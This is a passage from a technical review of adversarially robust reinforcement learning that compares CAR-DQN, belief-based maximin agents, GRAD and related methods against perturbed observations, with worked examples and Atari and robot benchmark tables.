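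The assumption is more plausible for Atari games at small radii. A perturbed image is usually not a frame the game could produce, so the assumption depends on whether an attacker can turn two real frames that call for different actions into the same image. At a radius of 1/255, the two frames could differ by at most 2/255 in every pixel, and moving a ball or a car usually changes some pixels by far more. Li and colleagues also show attacked frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the situation, and hence the best action, is unchanged.

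### Why a small average error can leave a fragile policy

If the optimal policy is robust, ordinary DQN agents should be robust too, because DQN is designed to learn that policy. Li and colleagues attribute these agents' lack of robustness to the way DQN averages its errors over the states the agent visits.

Suppose an agent spends 999 steps out of 1,000 in state A and one in state B, and an attacker can make A look like B. In both states, going forward is worth 10 and going left is worth 0, so the assumption holds. One network has the right values except that it rates going left in B at 12. A second network is wrong in both states, rating forward at 6 and left at 4.

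| Network | Average error | Largest error | Wrong choices without an attacker | Wrong choices under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only about going left in B | 0.006 | 12 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Wrong by 4 everywhere | 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The first network's average error is more than 600 times smaller. But an attacker can show it B at every step, and it will go left every time. The second network ranks the actions correctly in both states, so the attack has no effect. In general, if the largest error is less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions, the network always picks the best action.

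Li and colleagues state this in terms of $L^p$ norms. The $L^1$ norm adds up errors across the state space, higher values of $p$ give large errors more weight, and the $L^\infty$ norm is the largest error. They construct a task in which, for any finite $p$, a network can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ in the $L^p$ norm and choose well in nearly every state, yet every state has an observation within the attack radius that makes the network choose badly. If the $L^\infty$ error is small, only states near the boundary between two best actions are vulnerable. The construction proves that a policy can be fragile even when the average error is small, but it does not show how often training produces such a policy.

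Nobody knows $Q^*$ during training, so DQN reduces the Bellman error instead, the difference between $Q$ and its target $\mathcal TQ$, where $\mathcal T$ is the ordinary Bellman optimality operator. The largest Bellman error controls the largest value error. Since $\mathcal TQ^*=Q^*$ and $\mathcal T$ is a contraction,

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \|Q-\mathcal TQ\|_\infty+\|\mathcal TQ-\mathcal TQ^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \|Q-\mathcal TQ\|_\infty+\gamma\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty$$

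and therefore

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{\|Q-\mathcal TQ\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The example needs a value error below 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest Bellman error below 0.05 would guarantee this.

Li and colleagues' formal objective multiplies each error by how often the agent visits that state and action, which weakens the guarantee. State B's error of 12 then counts for at most 0.012. Their 2025 theorem requires the agent to visit every state and action with at least some minimum probability, and the guarantee weakens as that minimum falls.

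### The loss CAR-DQN minimises

The practical loss reaches rare observations by another route. For each stored step $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, CAR-DQN computes the usual target and looks for the permitted observation at which the network's estimate is furthest from it:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta}(s_i',a'),\qquad f_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\big|y_i-Q_\theta(\hat s,a_i)\big|$$

Here $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is DQN's slowly updated copy of the network. Suppose the agent once went left in A. The target for that step is zero, but the network's value for left is 12 when its input is B, so the step has an error of 12 even if the agent has never visited B. Steps on which the agent went forward don't expose this error, because the loss uses only the value of the recorded action. Correcting it therefore depends on occasional random exploration.

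Strictly, the network's estimate at $\hat s$ should match a target for $\hat s$, but the agent has no recorded step from $\hat s$, so CAR-DQN uses the target for the true state instead. In smooth environments, the resulting difference is at most proportional to the attack radius.

The loss then combines the errors in a batch, giving larger ones more weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{car}}=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{f_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\lambda}}$$

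If 31 steps have no error and one has an error of 3, that step gets 39 per cent of the weight at $\lambda=1$, compared with 3 per cent in a plain average. Only the largest error counts as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the loss approaches a plain average as $\lambda$ grows without bound. The trainer can search for $\hat s$ with PGD, which may miss the largest error, or use interval bounds, which may overstate it.

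The target contains no explicit estimate of how much damage an attack would do, but the loss can still make an agent cautious. In the example with N and M, steps from the two states set opposite targets for the same images, 10 and −10. The weighting pulls the network's ratings towards zero in both states. The network then rates "near" below "far", so the agent takes the safer route, though the theory does not cover this case.

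Li and colleagues tested the infinity-norm argument by changing the norm. With the $L^1$ norm, which gives the ordinary DQN loss, a RoadRunner agent scored 43,795 without an attacker and zero under PGD, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230. However, the $L^1$ agent was also trained without the search over perturbed observations. When they kept the search but averaged the errors in each batch equally, the agent scored 40,890 and 36,760. Using only the largest error in each batch is closest to the theory, but it gave the lowest scores of the three versions with the search, 25,160 and 24,540. Most of the robustness in this game therefore seems to come from the search, and CAR-DQN's weighting of the errors seems to improve it further.

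### Atari results

Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with three earlier methods at an attack radius of 1/255. They wrote their own version of WocaR-DQN because the original code prepares the game differently. The table gives averages over 50 episodes for agents trained with convex relaxation. The action certification rate is the share of frames in which bounds on the network guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action.

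| Game | Method | Natural | PGD | MinBest | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| | WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 99.2% |
| | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,232 | 99.1% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 98.2% |
| | WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,312 | 98.7% |
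| | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,347 | 97.4% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 45,226 | 81.9% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 46,082 | 99.4% |
| | WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 45,636 | 95.6% |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 47,526 | 76.0% |

In Pong, all four methods scored a perfect 21 under every condition. Their certification rates were 100 per cent for SA-DQN, 98.6 for CAR-DQN, 97.9 for WocaR-DQN and 89.8 for RADIAL-DQN.

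CAR-DQN had the highest natural return in RoadRunner, about two standard errors above the next best. Under MinBest, its lead over RADIAL-DQN was within sampling error. CAR-DQN had the lowest certification rate in all three games in the table. An uncertified frame may still be robust, since the bounds may be loose, but RADIAL-DQN offers much stronger guarantees in RoadRunner with a natural return about 6 per cent lower.

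These attacks were too weak to separate the methods well. In RoadRunner, WocaR-DQN has the same average under PGD and MinBest, which suggests that neither attack changed its actions. Li and colleagues used no learned attacker on Atari, which is a serious gap because RADIAL-DQN had looked strong under PGD in the 2022 RoadRunner tests but collapsed under a learned attacker.

The differences were clearer at larger radii. The next table gives the lower of the PGD and MinBest scores in RoadRunner for the same agents, which had trained for a radius of only 1/255.

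| Method | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 47,526 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

RADIAL-DQN held up best here. In BankHeist, CAR-DQN was the most robust at 5/255, scoring 1,191, while WocaR-DQN came second with 1,041.

When Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN for a radius of 5/255, it scored at least 38,150 in RoadRunner under attacks of that size, compared with 34,592 for RADIAL-DQN. But its natural return was 42,545, about 14 per cent lower than when they trained it for 1/255, either because the assumption fails more often at the larger radius or because training becomes harder.

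CAR-DQN took 14 hours to train, compared with 12 for RADIAL-DQN, 20 for WocaR-DQN and 27 for SA-DQN.

### CAR-PPO

In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the argument to algorithms that train a policy directly. They measured how far a policy is from a better one in each state and proved that a small average distance can leave every state vulnerable. CAR-PPO therefore evaluates PPO's clipped objective at the worst permitted observation and gives more weight to the worst samples in each batch.

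The first part resembles RADIAL's loss for PPO. CAR-PPO differs mainly in searching for actual observations instead of using bounds, and in its weighting.

The theory assumes a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, a robot's best joint force usually changes slightly whenever its position does, so the consistency assumption fails almost everywhere. The optimal policy may still be nearly robust if values change smoothly, but the theorem does not cover the robot experiments, which test a method inspired by it.

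These experiments did include the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported one with medium performance. The table gives the lowest return under six attacks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79 | 336 | −213 | −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 993 | 426 | 1,327 | 2,364 |
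| WocaR-PPO | 1,171 | 1,064 | 2,270 | 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO, using PGD | 1,652 | 4,303 | 4,860 | 3,099 |

CAR-PPO's natural returns were also higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, about the same on HalfCheetah, and 7 per cent lower on Ant. This is good evidence that a large gain in robustness can come with little loss of natural return.

The size of CAR-PPO's lead depends heavily on tuning. On Walker2d, its worst score was 4,303 with $\lambda=100$, but 1,098 with $\lambda=10$ and 1,362 with $\lambda=1{,}000$, only slightly above WocaR-PPO's. Li and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ with two search methods on each of four robots. In seven of the eight robot-method combinations, their main results use the value with the highest worst score.

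The experiments also test WocaR-PPO a third time. Every agent used a network without memory, which removes an advantage that competing methods had in Nakanishi and colleagues' re-test. WocaR-PPO still scored below SA-PPO on Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, where it had ranked first among PPO methods in the re-test, PA-AD cut its return to 1,064.

### The same optimum can be hard to reach

Even if the best natural policy and the best robust policy are identical, training for one may not lead to the other. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary policy-gradient training with training against the strongest attacker.

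| Robot | Natural return, ordinary | Natural return, attacked in training | Worst score, ordinary | Worst score, attacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Training against the attacker raised the worst score on every robot but lowered the natural return by 32 to 72 per cent. The group argues that both kinds of training stop at policies that no small change can improve, and that a strong attacker creates many such policies with low returns. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training so that the agent can get past them. Since the consistency assumption is doubtful for continuous actions, some of the loss may instead reflect a real conflict between natural and worst-case return.

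Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, leave such a conflict for the designer to resolve. They maximise natural return subject to a minimum worst-case return, and adjust the weight on robustness automatically, raising it when the agent falls below that minimum and lowering it otherwise. They approximate the constraint using bounds on the gap between natural and worst-case return. One of these bounds combines WocaR's worst-attack term with a smoothness penalty, which supports using the two together. In the example with N and M, the agent could take "near" for its higher natural return, but requiring a worst-case return of 3 would rule it out, because "near" guarantees at most zero.

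## Belief-based pessimistic Q-learning: worst-case reasoning at decision time

WocaR-RL, VALT and CAR-DQN do all their worst-case reasoning during training. Once deployed, their agents treat each observation as the true state. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) built an agent that also accounts for a possible attack each time it acts. It tracks which true states are consistent with its past observations and actions, then takes the action with the highest worst-case value over those states.

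### From the observation back to the state

WocaR-RL starts from a known true state and computes which actions an attacker could induce there. A deployed agent has the opposite problem, because it knows the observation $\hat s$ but not the state behind it. If the attacker can shift an observation by at most $\epsilon$, the true state must lie in $B(\hat s)$, the ball of the same size around the observation. The maximin rule picks the action

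$$\pi(\hat s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{s\in B(\hat s)}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a car's sensor shows an obstacle 20.5 metres away and may be wrong by one metre. Braking is worth 5 at any distance. Keeping going is worth 8 if the obstacle is at least 20 metres away and −100 if it is closer. An ordinary agent treats the reading as exact and keeps going. The maximin agent allows for an obstacle at 19.5 metres, so it brakes. If the reading was right, the maximin agent earns 3 less than the ordinary one.

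Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) had already added this rule to an ordinary trained DQN in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calling the method CARRL. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an attack cut the DQN's score from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. But in a collision-avoidance task, when they made CARRL allow for very large errors, the agent moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal.

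### Tracking the possible states

The ball around one observation often contains states that the agent's history rules out. Sun and Zheng's agent therefore keeps a belief $M_t$, the set of true states it could be in at step $t$. When an observation arrives, the agent discards the states that are too far from it. After acting, it works out where the remaining states could lead:

$$M'_t=M_t\cap B(\hat s_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=\{s':\ P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0\ \text{for some}\ s\in M'_t\}$$

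The maximin rule then takes its minimum over $M'_t$ instead of the whole ball. The belief always contains the true state if the agent knows the environment's dynamics and the attacker stays within the radius.

A robot is in a corridor of numbered cells, and its sensor may be wrong by one cell. The sensor reads 5, so the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves one cell to the right, which puts it in cell 5, 6 or 7. The sensor now reads 7, which rules out cell 5. The robot moves right again, to cell 7 or 8, and a reading of 9 leaves only cell 8.

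An attacker can prevent the agent from narrowing its belief by keeping the error constant. If the readings are 5, 6 and 7, three cells remain possible at every step. The agent can't narrow its belief with an accurate sensor either, because the sensor gives the same kind of sequence.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with memory can earn more than any memoryless policy. In the three-state ring from the state-adversarial MDP, for example, an agent that knew its starting state could count its moves, ignore its observations and earn the full 100, while the coin-tossing policy earns 50.

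Computing the exact belief is infeasible in large tasks, so Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN uses a recurrent network to produce 30 guesses at the true state from the agent's history. For Atari games, their DP-DQN uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to produce four cleaned versions of the current frame. It treats these as the possible states and does not use earlier frames.

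### Two pessimistic targets

Sun and Zheng also put the worst case into the Bellman target, in two different ways. For small tasks, their algorithm uses the value, in the true next state $s'$, of the action that the attacker would induce there:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(\nu_\pi(s'))\big)$$

where $\nu_\pi$ is the attacker's best response to the maximin policy. The DQN versions use the maximin value itself:

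$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\min_{m\in M'}Q(m,a')$$

where $M'$ is the belief. The second target can count losses in states the agent is not actually in. Training needs the true states for either target, or at least for building the belief.

The operator behind the first target is a contraction only while the policy stays fixed, and here the policy changes with every update of $Q$. Sun and Zheng give a counterexample with three states, in which every action leads to state 2 and the attacker can show any state. It compares two tables of action values:

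| Action | Table 1, value in state 2 | Table 1, lowest value | Table 2, value in state 2 | Table 2, lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 8 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The two full tables differ by at most 10 in any entry. In state 2, the maximin rule picks the first action under table 1, which is worth 11, and the second action under table 2, which is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, one update therefore widens the gap to 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so repeated updates may not converge.

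Venkatesh and colleagues apply this conclusion to the second target, but the counterexample doesn't cover that target. The maximin values in the two tables are 3 and −1, so the gap shrinks to 4. Taking a maximum of minima over fixed sets never widens the largest gap between two tables, so the second operator is a contraction if the beliefs stay fixed. In training, the beliefs change with the agent's behaviour, so convergence is not guaranteed.

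Sun and Zheng bound the combined long-run loss from attacks and caution when rewards and transitions change smoothly. The bound is proportional to the attack radius, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it multiplies the error from a single step by 19,900, so it is informative only for tiny radii.

### Results against WocaR-DQN

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN on a continuous 10 by 10 map with a pot of gold worth 200 and a bomb worth −50, and DP-DQN on two Atari games. The table gives each agent's lowest average across the PGD, MinBest and PA-AD attacks, with ten episodes per attack. The last column shows BP-DQN for the map and the standard version of DP-DQN for the games.

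| Task | Radius | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | BP-DQN or DP-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.1 | −98 | −100 | −100 | 147 |
| Map | 0.5 | −100 | −100 | −63 | 114 |
| Pong | 3/255 | 18.7 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Pong | 15/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 19.3 |
| Freeway | 3/255 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| Freeway | 15/255 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 28.6 |

The comparison on the map is weak evidence about WocaR's robustness, because WocaR-DQN had not learned the task. Its return without an attacker was −63, compared with 157 for ordinary DQN. Sun and Zheng ran WocaR-DQN with the default settings from the WocaR paper.

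DP-DQN's advantage on the games appears at the largest radius. At 3/255, RADIAL-DQN scored higher in both games. Sun and Zheng used agents that RADIAL's developers had trained, and these agents did far better in Freeway than the RADIAL-DQN agent that Liang and colleagues tested.

Pessimism contributed little in Pong. Under PA-AD at 15/255, an ordinary DQN that acted on a single cleaned image scored 18.8, while the full method scored 19.3. The diffusion model works because pixel noise produces frames that the game could never show. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks that go beyond small pixel shifts and change an image's meaning still cause large losses for DP-DQN.

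On the map, the maximin rule and the history both contributed to BP-DQN's performance. Under PGD at radius 0.5, BP-DQN averaged 176. It averaged −71 with the maximin rule but no history, and an ordinary DQN that acted on one predicted state averaged 46.

BP-DQN also relies on true states during training. When Sun and Zheng replaced them with estimates from attacked observations, its return under PA-AD at radius 0.5 fell from 177 to 13. They describe the losses in this experiment as small, which does not fit that result.

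### Separating the target from the decision rule

BP-DQN uses the worst case both to learn values and to choose actions, so its results don't show which use makes it robust. If the learned values were enough for robustness, the agent could drop the maximin search after training and take the action with the highest value at the observed state.

Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two with a variant called PB-GT ("pessimistic behaviour, greedy target"), which gathers data under attack with the maximin rule but learns from the ordinary Bellman target. They then tested each Q-function with each decision rule.

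The main task is a 5 by 5 grid with no discounting. The reward is −1 for each step, +10 for reaching gold and −10 for hitting a bomb. An episode ends after at most 1,000 steps, so a score near −1,000 means the agent wandered until it reached the step limit. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any adjacent one.

Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the training 500 times and tested the agents against 21 learned attackers, six of which could see the agent's belief. The worst-of-22 score is an agent's lowest average score across these attackers and the case with no attacker. The table also gives the average score against the three attackers trained for each combination, which could see the belief when the agent was a maximin agent.

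| Q-function | Decision rule | No attacker | Own attackers | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |

The maximin rule had a better worst-of-22 score than the greedy rule in 89.6 per cent of runs with the pessimistic Q-function and in 76.4 per cent with the PB-GT Q-function. When both agents used the maximin rule, the pessimistic Q-function beat PB-GT's in 65.4 per cent of runs. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the decision rule.

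The two contributions are harder to rank on the averages, because the effect of each depends on which is added first. Starting from PB-GT with the greedy rule, switching to maximin added 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic Q-function added another 104. In the opposite order, the pessimistic Q-function lost 25 points and the maximin rule then added 231. The pessimistic Q-function helped only when the agent also used the maximin rule. Part of its effect may come from the different states the agent visited in training.

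The rule's contribution is clearer against the 15 attackers that could not see the belief. The maximin agents' worst scores against them averaged −496 and −543, compared with −976 and −950 for the greedy agents.

Sun and Zheng left open whether an attacker could exploit the belief, and these results suggest that it can. When attackers trained against the maximin agents could see the belief, the average score fell from −159 to −435 with the pessimistic Q-function and from −352 to −611 with PB-GT's Q-function. PB-GT scored higher, at −564, when it used the greedy rule against attackers trained to beat it, so maximin gave its Q-function no clear protection from such attackers.

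### The cost of caution without an attacker

The full pessimistic method scored −687 when nobody attacked it, compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning. It ran out of time in about 70 per cent of these episodes. The Q-function was usually sound, since acting greedily on the same values gave a median score of 7.

The cause is that the agent's belief stays too wide. It considered an average of 3.6 cells possible without an attacker, compared with 2.5 under attack. As in the corridor, accurate readings reveal little to an agent that must allow for a constant error, while an attacker who keeps changing the error helps the agent narrow down its position. On such a small map, three or four possible cells often include one beside the bomb.

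In 268 of the 500 runs, the full method did worse with no attacker than against any of the 21 learned ones. Each attacker could have matched the no-attacker result by reporting the true cell at every step. The learned attackers were therefore well short of optimal in those runs, and the true worst case may be lower than the table shows.

Venkatesh and colleagues propose using maximin only when the belief is large or the best two actions have similar values. On this grid, the first condition could make the agent use maximin more often when there is no attacker, because the belief is larger then. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, also consider maximin methods too conservative. They weight the possible states by probability and train the agent to limit the return it loses to false observations. In the car example, an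 agent that maximised its expected value would keep going if it estimated the chance of an obstacle within 20 metres to be below about 3 per cent. That chance is hard to estimate when an attacker chooses the readings.

### A continuous grid and CartPole

For a continuous version of the grid, Venkatesh and colleagues computed a box of possible positions from the known dynamics. The table gives averages over five training runs, with attackers that had no access to the box.

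| Q-function | Decision rule | No attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.4 | −15.1 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 4.6 | −17.6 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The maximin rule gave nearly all the protection here and lowered the score only slightly when there was no attacker. The pessimistic target added nothing, and PB-GT's Q-function did better with maximin in all five runs. History was essential. In a larger set of ten runs, a pessimistic agent that considered the whole ball at each step, without using history to narrow it, scored −28.2 under a learned attacker, below ordinary DQN's −18.1.

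In CartPole, where the maximum score was 500, the group added the maximin rule to an ordinary DQN without retraining it. A random search for damaging observations cut the greedy agent's score to 300, but the maximin agent still scored 500. This agrees with Everett and colleagues' finding that the rule can protect an ordinary DQN. Fine-tuning with the pessimistic target gave a score of 459.

Under other attacks, the maximin agent did not always outperform the greedy agent. With the worst of nine constant errors in the pole readings, the maximin agent scored 429 and the greedy agent 179. At twice the radius, they scored 140 and 11 over two runs. Under a step-by-step search at that larger radius, however, the maximin agent scored 191 and the greedy agent 500. The maximin agent also needed an accurate belief. When a learned belief network replaced the box, it scored only 132 even without an attacker.

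### Implications for agents that act greedily

On the small grid, pessimistic values did not protect an agent that acted greedily. Its worst-of-22 score was −976, slightly below ordinary Q-learning's −969. This casts doubt on whether a pessimistic target is enough by itself, but it is not evidence that WocaR-RL fails, because Venkatesh and colleagues did not test WocaR-RL.

The pessimistic target assumes that the agent will keep using the maximin rule, so the greedy agent no longer follows the policy its values depend on. WocaR-RL instead evaluates the policy the agent will actually use, and also smooths that policy. The lookup table in the grid experiment had no smoothness regulariser.

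The attack was also large relative to the task. An error of one cell on a 5 by 5 grid can easily change which action is best, while a shift of 1/255 in an Atari image rarely does. At an attack radius of 1/255, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN agents act greedily and still score well under the standard attacks.

The grid results agree with Nakanishi and colleagues' experiment with VALT on Ant, where removing the attacker from the policy update did much more harm than removing it from the critic's target. In both cases, the agent's response to false observations mattered more than pessimism in its value estimates. Adding the maximin rule to a trained WocaR-DQN agent would test whether the two kinds of pessimism complement each other.

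### Computing cost per decision

Acting greedily also keeps each decision cheap. Venkatesh and colleagues measured the time per action in milliseconds:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Maximin agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 grid | 0.008 | 0.055 | 6.8 |
| Continuous grid | 0.035 | 0.081 | 2.3 |
| CartPole | 0.034 | 1.14 | 34 |

A millisecond is short enough for many controllers, but the number of points to check doubles with each additional sensor reading. The CartPole agent checks two values for each of four readings, or 16 points. The same scheme would need 2,048 points for Hopper's 11 readings and about $2.6\times10^{33}$ for Ant's 111. CARRL avoids checking every point by computing bounds on the network's output. It took 0.68 milliseconds per decision in CartPole, compared with 0.24 for the DQN alone.

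Image cleaning takes more computing time. In Pong, DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames a second and a faster version processed 93, compared with 635 for WocaR-DQN. All these agents choose from a short list of actions, whereas a robot with continuous joint forces would also have to search for the best action at every step.

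## Attacks that differ from the assumed worst case

The methods described so far prepare for an attacker that acts at every step, does as much damage as the attack radius allows, and chooses each false observation regardless of the previous one. Real disturbances are often smoother or less frequent. Some attacks also change an image by far more than the radius allows while keeping it realistic. An agent trained for the standard worst case may be badly prepared for any of these.

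### Perturbations linked over time

If the wind is pushing a robot to the left, it will probably still be doing so a fraction of a second later. The standard attacker can instead reverse direction at every step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, ruled out such jumps. Their group includes all four developers of WocaR-RL. If $p_t$ is the difference between the false observation and the true state at step $t$, a temporally coupled attack must satisfy two limits:

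$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

The group usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$. On HalfCheetah, where $\epsilon$ is 0.15, a perturbation can then change by at most 0.03 per step, so going from one extreme to the other takes at least ten steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least twice $\epsilon$, the limit on change per step has no effect.

Their defence, the game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defence (GRAD), brings back trained attackers. Whereas ATLA trains one agent against one attacker, GRAD keeps a growing population of each:

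1. The trainer plays every agent policy against every attacker and records the average returns in a table.
2. From this table, the trainer computes a Nash equilibrium, which gives the share of the time that each side should use each of its policies.
3. The trainer trains a new agent policy against attackers drawn from their equilibrium mixture, and a new attacker against the agent's mixture.
4. Both new policies join the populations, and the process repeats until neither side can gain much.

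This can stop the cycling in the three-state ring, where the agent alternated between two policies that each earned 100 against one attacker and zero against the other. With both policies in its population, the agent uses each half the time and averages 50 against either attacker. However, both policies stay when they observe state 3, so an agent that starts in state 1 still earns zero against an attacker that shows state 3 whenever the true state is 1. GRAD would add that attacker and continue.

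Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and the agent has a finite set of actions. The proof assumes that each new policy is close to the best response, and in the worst case the populations must include every deterministic policy. The proof does not cover robots with continuous actions.

The group says it returned to trained attackers mainly because agents that prepare for unrestricted attacks may become too conservative and cannot adapt to the attacks they actually face. A trained attacker is also easier to restrict than WocaR's reachable action set, since the trainer only has to clip the attacker's perturbations to the new limits.

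The table gives average returns under the strongest attack found for each agent. PA-ATLA trained against a coupled attacker here.

| Agent | Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-PPO | Ordinary | 2,570 | 2,715 | 4,225 | 3,145 |
| GRAD | Ordinary | 2,899 | 3,108 | 4,447 | 3,397 |
| PA-ATLA | Coupled | 2,286 | 2,095 | 3,572 | 2,594 |
| WocaR-PPO | Coupled | 2,298 | 2,562 | 4,136 | 3,046 |
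| GRAD | Coupled | 2,867 | 2,945 | 4,526 | 3,519 |

On Humanoid, a human-shaped robot with 376 sensor readings, GRAD scored 2,864 under coupled attacks and WocaR-PPO scored 1,974. When the second limit applied to the distance from the average of the last ten perturbations, WocaR-PPO's scores on the five robots changed by at most about 6 per cent.

Coupling lowered WocaR-PPO's scores by 2 to 11 per cent on the four robots in the table. But every coupled attack is also a permitted ordinary attack, so coupling cannot make the true worst case worse. The ordinary attackers must have missed stronger attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that the restriction helps an attacker learn by leaving fewer perturbations to search, and that a steady push in one direction can be harder to balance against than alternating pushes.

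These results are weak evidence that WocaR-RL optimises for the wrong attacker. More than half of GRAD's lead on each robot was already present under ordinary attacks. PA-ATLA trained for coupled attacks and still did worse under them than WocaR-PPO, so training for the right kind of attack was not enough by itself. GRAD also trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, compared with 2 million and 10 million for the ATLA agents. GRAD's training took about 20 hours on each smaller robot and 40 hours on Ant and Humanoid, using one graphics card.

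Belaire and colleagues argue against relying on trained attackers at all, because agents trained only on known attacks remain vulnerable to new kinds.

### A reachable set with memory

WocaR-RL could allow for coupling by including the latest perturbation in the critic's input. Let $Q(s,p,a)$ be the worst-attack value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the attacker has just used perturbation $p$. The operator becomes

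$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,p,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\substack{\|p'\|\le\epsilon\\ \|p'-p\|\le\bar\epsilon}}Q\big(s',p',\pi(s'+p')\big)\Big]$$

In the example of the car that brakes within 20 metres of an obstacle, an attacker who can shift the distance reading by up to one metre can make the car brake at once when the obstacle is 20.5 metres away. If the shift starts at zero and can change by only 0.2 metres per step, the attacker needs three steps.

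Ordinary stored steps would still be enough to train this critic. Once the agent has acted, the reward and next state do not depend on the perturbation, so the trainer can pair a stored step with any permitted $p$. But the minimum can no longer be taken over actions alone, because two perturbations that induce the same action leave the attacker with different options at the next step. The trainer would have to search over perturbations, using a critic with 111 extra inputs on Ant.

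The GRAD experiments do not include such a version of WocaR. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a critic that estimates the worst-case safety cost under coupled attacks. However, its formula for the reachable set includes every action that an attacker could induce from anywhere in the ball, so the coupling does not affect the estimate. The limit on changes also grows at each step by a fraction $\alpha$ of the perturbation's size. With a starting limit of 0.03, $\alpha = 0.1$ and perturbations that stay at a size of 0.15, the limit reaches 0.3 after 18 steps and no longer restricts an attacker with a radius of 0.15.

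Xu and colleagues report safety costs up to 190 times lower than those of existing methods. Their method also adds two constraints on the agent's rewards, so this figure does not measure the effect of the critic alone. The training target printed in the paper takes the minimum cost over reachable actions, while their operator takes the maximum. This mismatch is probably a mistake.

The same issue arises when disturbances affect the environment itself. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier, 2024) argues that treating such disturbances as independent makes policies too conservative.

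### Attacks weaker than the worst case

Many agents will rarely be attacked, or will face attackers who can corrupt their sensors only occasionally. An attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, and even then the best attack is hard to learn. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that a single policy built for the strongest attack gives up too much return in these conditions.

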